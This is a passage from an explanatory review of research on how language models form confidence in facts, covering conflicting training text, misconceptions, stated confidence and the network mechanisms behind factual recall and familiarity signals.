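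The preference for newspaper style over novels disappeared when other texts agreed with the two styles equally often, and it reversed when they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten. Agreement with other text can therefore create such preferences, although the experiments don't prove that it did so in the original pretraining. LLaMA-2 learned from newspapers and scientific reports faster even when there were no contradictions, so formal text may be easier for it to learn from.

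In a 3 to 1 split, the more common claim's lead may therefore be smaller than 1.10 if its 300 statements come from social media and the other claim's 100 come from newspapers. But a source's advantage depends on agreement with other texts rather than on truth, so an error that newspapers repeat could benefit too.

A model's existing knowledge can also help identify contradictory claims. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) scored new claims by how strongly they conflicted with what the model already favored. The score ranked a false claim about a known fact above a true new claim 83% of the time. For false claims about invented people, the figure was 49%, no better than guessing, because the model had no earlier preference for them to contradict. Ordinary pretraining doesn't filter claims this way.

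### Facts that change and facts people dispute

A corpus can contradict itself even if every statement was true when it was written. Suppose a city had one mayor for nine years and then a new one for a year, with the same amount of text about the mayor each year. A model that ignored dates and matched frequencies would give the old mayor a probability of 0.90 and the new one 0.10, so the margin of the current answer would be −2.20. For a disputed fact, the probabilities would reflect how often people express each view.

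Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, tested whether models are less certain about such facts. Their dataset has 2,500 questions about stable facts, 2,495 about facts that change and 694 about disputed ones. They identified changing facts by the number of edits in the database Wikidata, and disputed facts by edits that users had reversed in controversial Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten answers per question and calculated semantic entropy, which is higher when the answers have more varied meanings. They also gave each model a passage with either the original answer or a replacement, and recorded how often it switched to the answer in the passage:

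| Measure | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, stable facts | 17.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Entropy, changing facts | 17.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Entropy, disputed facts | 19.0 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Switched, stable facts | 78% | 71% | 61% |
| Switched, changing facts | 61% | 52% | 45% |
| Switched, disputed facts | 64% | 63% | 60% |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that changing and disputed facts cause more internal conflict, but the entropy results are mixed. Llama-2 was slightly less uncertain about changing facts than stable ones, and Qwen2 was about equally uncertain about stable and disputed ones. Without a passage, the models answered only 7% to 13% of the questions about stable and changing facts correctly, so much of the variation in their answers may come from not knowing the facts rather than from having learned conflicting versions of them.

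The results for switching are more consistent, with all three models switching most often on stable facts. This is the opposite of what small margins would suggest, since a passage should easily change a model's answer if contradictory text has left it nearly undecided. For Llama-2 on changing facts, entropy had almost no correlation with how far a passage shifted the model's answers. The number of edits was a better predictor, but edits can also correct mistakes or add details, so they are only a rough guide to contradictions in training text. All three models were also instruction-tuned, so their use of passages may partly come from post-training.

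### Popular misconceptions

When a misconception is popular, many people give the same wrong answer instead of many different ones. If the misconception is more common in the corpus than the correction, a model that matches those frequencies will have a negative truth margin. Lin, Hilton and Evans designed TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, in 2021 to test whether models repeat such misconceptions. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A larger model can reproduce its training text more closely, including the misconceptions in it.

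Later models still have the problem, and even the best released model in the comparison by Yao and colleagues got about a third of the questions wrong. These tests were multiple-choice, so the scores aren't comparable with the original 58%. They also don't show whether larger models still do worse. The questions have been public since 2021, so a higher score may partly reflect training text about the test.

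Repeated sampling can expose a guessed birthday because the date changes from one answer to the next, but it may not expose a misconception. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. One model made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three additional answers. The other made eight and repeated two of them every time. Meyer and colleagues attribute such agreement to shared misconceptions, although 17 errors are too few to show how common this agreement is.

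### Where stated confidence comes from

A model's stated confidence, such as "90% sure", also has sources in its training text. Studies disagree on how well it tracks correctness. In the same trivia test, Meyer and colleagues found that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 95% of the time. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models, whose stated confidence was higher for correct answers than for fabrications only 28% to 36% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of the difference is probably due to the types of error, since a model may express less confidence in a wrong trivia answer but not in a detail it has invented.

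Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the training text that influences models' stated confidence. They tested 11 models, all post-trained versions of OLMo, OLMo-2 or Llama. Each model answered a question and then gave the probability that its answer was correct. The researchers searched the training text for ten passages that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply.

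They then estimated the influence of each passage by comparing two gradients, which give the direction in which training would change the weights. One was for the passage and the other was for the full exchange, including the stated confidence. If the two point in a similar direction, training on the passage should also make the exchange more probable. For each question, they compared every passage about its subject with every passage about confidence and counted which had more influence. A ratio above 1 means that passages about the subject won more often:

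| Model | Pretraining text | Post-training text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 1.12 | 1.72 |
| OLMo-2 13B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The two smaller models relied slightly more on pretraining text about the subject, and the larger one relied more on text about confidence. The differences are modest. A ratio of 1.12 means subject passages won about 53% of the comparisons, and 0.75 means they won about 43%. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial wording, but one 13-billion-parameter model is too few to show that size causes the difference.

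It is also unclear how much the method reveals about the confidence itself. When the researchers left the stated probability out of the calculation, the overall ratios changed by at most 0.05, which they take as a sign that the method is robust. But an explanation of why a model gave a probability of 0.9 rather than 0.5 should depend on that number, so the ratios may mostly reflect the influence of text on the question, the answer and the request.

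The passages about confidence also didn't have to sound certain, because the search selected them for words such as "confidence". It could select a passage explaining how to estimate a probability, but would usually miss an assertive statement about an unrelated fact. Testing the effect of assertive wording would require training on confident and hedged versions of the same claim, then measuring both the truth margin and the stated confidence. The experiments on newspaper style come closest to this test, but they changed the formality of the text rather than how certain it sounded.

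Later stages of post-training raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others, but generally didn't move it across 1. Xia and colleagues think this may mean that pretraining determines which kind of text has more influence. Researchers could check this directly by running the same test on the original base models, with solved examples to show them how to state a probability.

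## Which parts of the network carry confidence in a fact

A base model's lead for "Canberra" over "Sydney" is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network, so researchers can look for its source inside the model as well as in the training text. Most language models today are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the prompt and update it in dozens of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to the vector. After the last layer, the model calculates the logits from the final token's vector.

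### From the name to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two GPT models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Recall had three main steps:

1. In the early layers, attention gathers the parts of the name at its last token, and feed-forward layers add related information there. For "Iron Man", this included Marvel, Stark and armor.
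2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the final token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention from the final token to the name selects the attribute that the prompt asks for.

In one experiment, blocking the final token's attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words had the largest effect in earlier layers, where the probability fell by 35% to 45%.

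They also converted the vector at the end of the name into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens. In the upper layers, nearly half of these tokens came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off early feed-forward layers in the smaller model cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. For 68% of the prompts, the answer was the top-ranked token in attention's output to the final token in at least one layer, compared with 31% for the feed-forward layers.

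Meng and colleagues had used a different intervention, causal tracing, which *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes as three runs of the same prompt. The first run is normal. The second adds noise to the name, which makes the right answer less probable. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal vector from the normal run. If the answer's probability recovers, that vector carried information the model needed. Meng and colleagues' edits to facts also worked best at the last token of the name, in the middle layers.

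*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early feed-forward layers were important for factual recall in GPT-type models, but that attention had a larger role in Qwen-type models. Geva and colleagues cite a finding that researchers can change a fact by editing weights outside the place where tracing locates it, so a successful intervention doesn't show that a fact is stored in only one place.

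### Where a margin can become large or small

Just before the model calculates the logits, a step called layer normalisation divides the final vector by its standard deviation, s. For two single-token answers, and leaving out fixed terms, this gives:

truth margin = [sum over parts of (u_true − u_false) · c] ÷ s

Here c is what one part of the network added to the vector, and u is the set of output weights for a token. Each part therefore raises or lowers the margin by a definite amount, and s scales the total.

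Suppose that attention to "Australia" contributes +6 towards Canberra over Sydney, a feed-forward layer contributes −1, and a general preference for common words contributes another −1. The table shows how changes to these invented numbers affect the margin:

| Change | Sum | s | Truth margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | +2.0 |
| Attention contributes 3 instead of 6 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Attention contributes 1, because it also retrieves Sydney | −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
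| Preference for common words contributes −3 | 2 | 2 | +1.0 |
| s is 2.5 instead of 2 | 4 | 2.5 | +1.6 |

Every change except the last can reverse the answer if it is large enough.

A small margin could arise early, if the model retrieves little about a subject, or late, if it retrieves a lot but doesn't separate the right attribute from similar ones. Geva and colleagues found that the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the name's vector before attention selected it. The description of a subject therefore contains many competing terms, and much of the margin may depend on the selection step. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier proposal that hallucinations arise at these same two points. But Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers and didn't compare them with a specific false answer, so we can't tell from their results which step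 usually makes a margin small.

### How often a relation must appear to become linear

If the network has learned a relation well, a simple formula can sometimes approximate the path from subject to answer. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, by Merullo and colleagues, tested this for 25 relations, such as countries and their capitals. The formula is:

answer vector ≈ W × subject vector + b

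The subject vector comes from a middle layer and the answer vector from the last one. The same matrix W and vector b must work for every subject, mapping "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" and "Cat Stevens" to "guitar". The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples per relation by calculating how small changes in the subject vector affected the answer vector. They then used W and b to edit subject vectors so that the model would, for example, answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

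They compared this score with how often the subjects and answers appeared in the same training sequence, using eight checkpoints of each OLMo model. The correlation was 0.82. A relation's average score was above 0.9 once its subject-answer pairs had appeared together, on average, about this often:

| Model | Average joint appearances per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J 6B | 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | 4,000 |

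In the OLMo models, the stage of training made no difference. A relation that passed the threshold within the first 41 billion tokens was already very likely to be linear. The two larger models had lower thresholds, but with only three models, this is weak evidence that size has an effect.

These are averages over a whole relation, so they don't mean that a model needs 1,000 mentions to learn one fact. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the two appeared together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for that relation was 44%, so a model can recall facts without a linear formula for the relation.

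The researchers next tried to work backwards from a model to its training text. They trained a regression on one model and used it to predict counts in the other model's corpus, after adjusting for corpus size. The table shows how often the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true count:

| Count and information used | Trained on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | Trained on GPT-J, tested on OLMo |
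|---|---|---|
| Answer alone: linearity | 65% | 49% |
| Answer alone: log-probability and accuracy | 42% | 41% |
| Answer alone: always guessing the average | 31% | 41% |
| Subject with answer: linearity | 76% | 68% |
| Subject with answer: log-probability and accuracy | 66% | 60% |
| Subject with answer: always guessing the average | 57% | 67% |

Linearity helped predict how common an answer was, at least from OLMo to GPT-J. It was much less useful for joint counts, where guessing the average did almost as well in one direction. Some individual errors were also huge, such as the regression's prediction of nearly a million appearances for the constellation Boötes, which appeared 2,817 times.

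The weak results for log-probability are more relevant to confidence. The researchers included log-probability because they expected models to be more confident about frequent terms, but it predicted both counts poorly in relations that the regression hadn't seen. Frequency and confidence could still be linked within a single relation, because log-probabilities aren't directly comparable between relations with one right answer and relations with many. The test also didn't subtract the log-probability of a false answer.

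Later work supports the idea that the subject's vector already contains many answers in a form that is easy to read. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict something from a model's internal vectors. The probes ranked the right answer first for 53% to 55% of new subjects in three models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) found that, in all seven models tested, relations were more linear when the subject's vector contained more information about the subject, even after adjusting for how common the answer tokens were.

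All of this evidence is correlational, since Merullo and colleagues didn't retrain the models on altered text. But the pattern fits the signal-to-noise account by Smith and colleagues, in which more mentions strengthen the signal for the right answer.

### Neurons that change how spread out the output is

The last layer can still adjust confidence after the model has recalled a fact. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied two types of neuron in the last feed-forward network. One type, entropy neurons, changes how widely the model spreads probability over the vocabulary. Entropy is the usual measure of this spread, and is zero when one token has all the probability.

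Entropy neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the final vector has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions hardly affect any logit. The neurons' output lies almost entirely in these directions. It increases s, so normalisation shrinks all the logits together, as in the last row of the Canberra example. The model becomes less confident but usually keeps the same top answer.

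To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average, once letting s change and once holding it fixed. Fixing s removed much of the effect of replacing entropy neurons' activity, but made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. Changes in s accounted for about 80% of that effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

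In GPT-2 Small, one neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented very large losses on confident wrong ones. Models predict the next token with very high confidence when a text repeats itself, and this neuron had the largest effect of the entropy neurons tested on such text. Preventing its activation from rising above its earlier average cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so training with it would favour such a neuron.

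The second type, token frequency neurons, raises or lowers each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the corpus. If such a neuron adds k times this logarithm, the truth margin changes by:

k × ln(frequency of true answer ÷ frequency of false answer)

Token frequency neurons can shift each token's logit by k times the natural log of its frequency. If "Sydney" is five times as common as "Canberra" and k is 0.2, the logit lead of "Canberra" over "Sydney" falls by 0.32. Unlike entropy neurons, token frequency neurons can reverse a lead smaller than that.

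When Pythia 410M was uncertain, its output tended to resemble the overall frequencies of tokens in the corpus. On average, the model predicted common tokens more often than they occurred, so a neuron that suppressed them and favoured rare ones moved the output closer to those frequencies.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing three entropy neurons from GPT-2 Medium changed the entropy much more than the loss, as we would expect if these neurons mainly control how spread out the model's probabilities are. But *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that removing entropy neurons had a larger effect than removing random neurons on whether models used the prompt or their stored knowledge. Entropy neurons therefore seem to influence which answer the model gives in some cases.

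Entropy neurons are also an obvious candidate to explain why margins stretch after fine-tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in base and post-trained models. It concluded that they can't explain the change in confidence. But the comparison covers the neurons' weights, and the same neurons could be more or less active after tuning.

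Stolfo and colleagues tested ordinary next-token prediction, not factual questions. Their results show that parts of the last layer can change confidence, but they don't show how much these parts contribute to the margin on a fact. It is also unclear what activates the neurons, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues looked earlier in the network for a signal that separates names a model has learned facts about from names it hasn't. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's vectors down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts.

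"Do I Know This Entity?" tested Gemma 2 base models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. In the middle layers, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men", but not on the correct versions. The paper also reports similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

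Both the autoencoders and the search used base models, so these features exist before fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues then strengthened them in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, while strengthening the known-name feature could make it invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. They conclude that fine-tuning had connected an existing signal to the new behaviour of declining to answer.

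The features also affected recall. The attention that extracts attributes was stronger for known names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature weakened this attention even for a known name. This suggests that familiarity could increase confidence by strengthening the attention contribution in the Canberra example.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, dispute how much the chat model normally relies on these features. They confirmed that the features separate known from unknown names and that the original intervention works. On 400 new questions about unknown names, the intervention raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But it pushes the feature far beyond any value found on ordinary text. When they set the unknown-name feature to a high but natural value, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

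They also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown names. "Installing" means copying the value from the unknown name into the question about the known one, to see whether the model starts to decline. "Removing" is the reverse. The table gives the effects as shares of the natural difference in how often the model declined:

| What they swapped | Installing | Removing |
|---|---|---|
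| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference between known and unknown names, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference between known and unknown names, Llama | 89% | 7% |

None of the effects for the two published features was statistically distinguishable from zero. The average difference, a direction calculated from many names instead of a single feature, had much larger effects. In Llama, its natural value was almost enough to make the model decline to answer, but removing it changed little, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. To check the method, Che and Li swapped a set of grammar features in a small Pythia model, and both effects were about 95%.

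A feature can therefore predict confidence without affecting it, or change behaviour when forced to an extreme value without having much effect normally. Che and Li's results are strong evidence that neither published feature is the main switch for declining to answer. But Che and Li tested chat models and didn't measure truth margins, so their results don't show that base models ignore familiarity. The finding that strengthening the unknown-name feature reduces attention also needs testing at values the feature normally takes.

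Some base features survive fine-tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* calculated the average difference between a model's vectors for true and false statements. Probes built from this difference in the Llama-3.1-8B base model worked about as well on the tuned versions as probes built from those versions themselves. Adding the difference to a model's vectors could also switch its verdict between "TRUE" and "FALSE". This is an intervention, but the objection about natural values may apply to it too.

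### Knowing a name without knowing the fact

The features that Ferrando and colleagues found concern whole entities. They class a player as known if the model gives the player's team and height correctly, even if it gets the birthplace wrong. The familiarity signal can therefore be strong even when the model lacks the particular fact.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both in four instruction-tuned Polish models. For athletes, cities, writers and musicians, the test used 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. A linear probe scored 0.99 to 1.00 at telling famous names from invented ones, where 0.5 is guessing, even in the smallest model. But the number of famous athletes that the models described correctly in all five attempts depended heavily on size:

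| Parameters | Fully correct, of 42 | Correct on the main facts, of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The strict count is somewhat too harsh because it treated some cut-off answers as wrong. With either count, a model could recognise a name long before it could reliably describe the person. Right and wrong answers about the famous athletes were also much harder to tell apart, and the probe's results varied widely between models. The models hardly used the familiarity signal to decline or hedge. In 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 of them about obscure or invented ones, they declined twice and hedged once.

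Brzezinka also measured how widely activity was spread over the network's neurons before the model answered. These measures detected invented names better than comparing five sampled answers did, but they were worse at detecting wrong answers about famous athletes. This makes sense if the activity before an answer mainly shows whether the model has information about the subject, while the variation in its answers depends on whether it can settle on one attribute. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly concludes that internal states mainly reflect recall rather than truth. A popular misconception could produce the same signs of recall as a correct fact.

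Familiarity could also increase confidence in a wrong answer. If a familiar name strengthens attention to everything the model associates with it, that includes false associations. The runner-up gap would grow whether the model's preferred answer was true or false, but the truth margin would grow only if the model associated the subject more strongly with the true answer. To test this, an experimenter could set familiarity features in a base model to natural values and measure both gaps, separately for facts the model gets right and facts it gets wrong.
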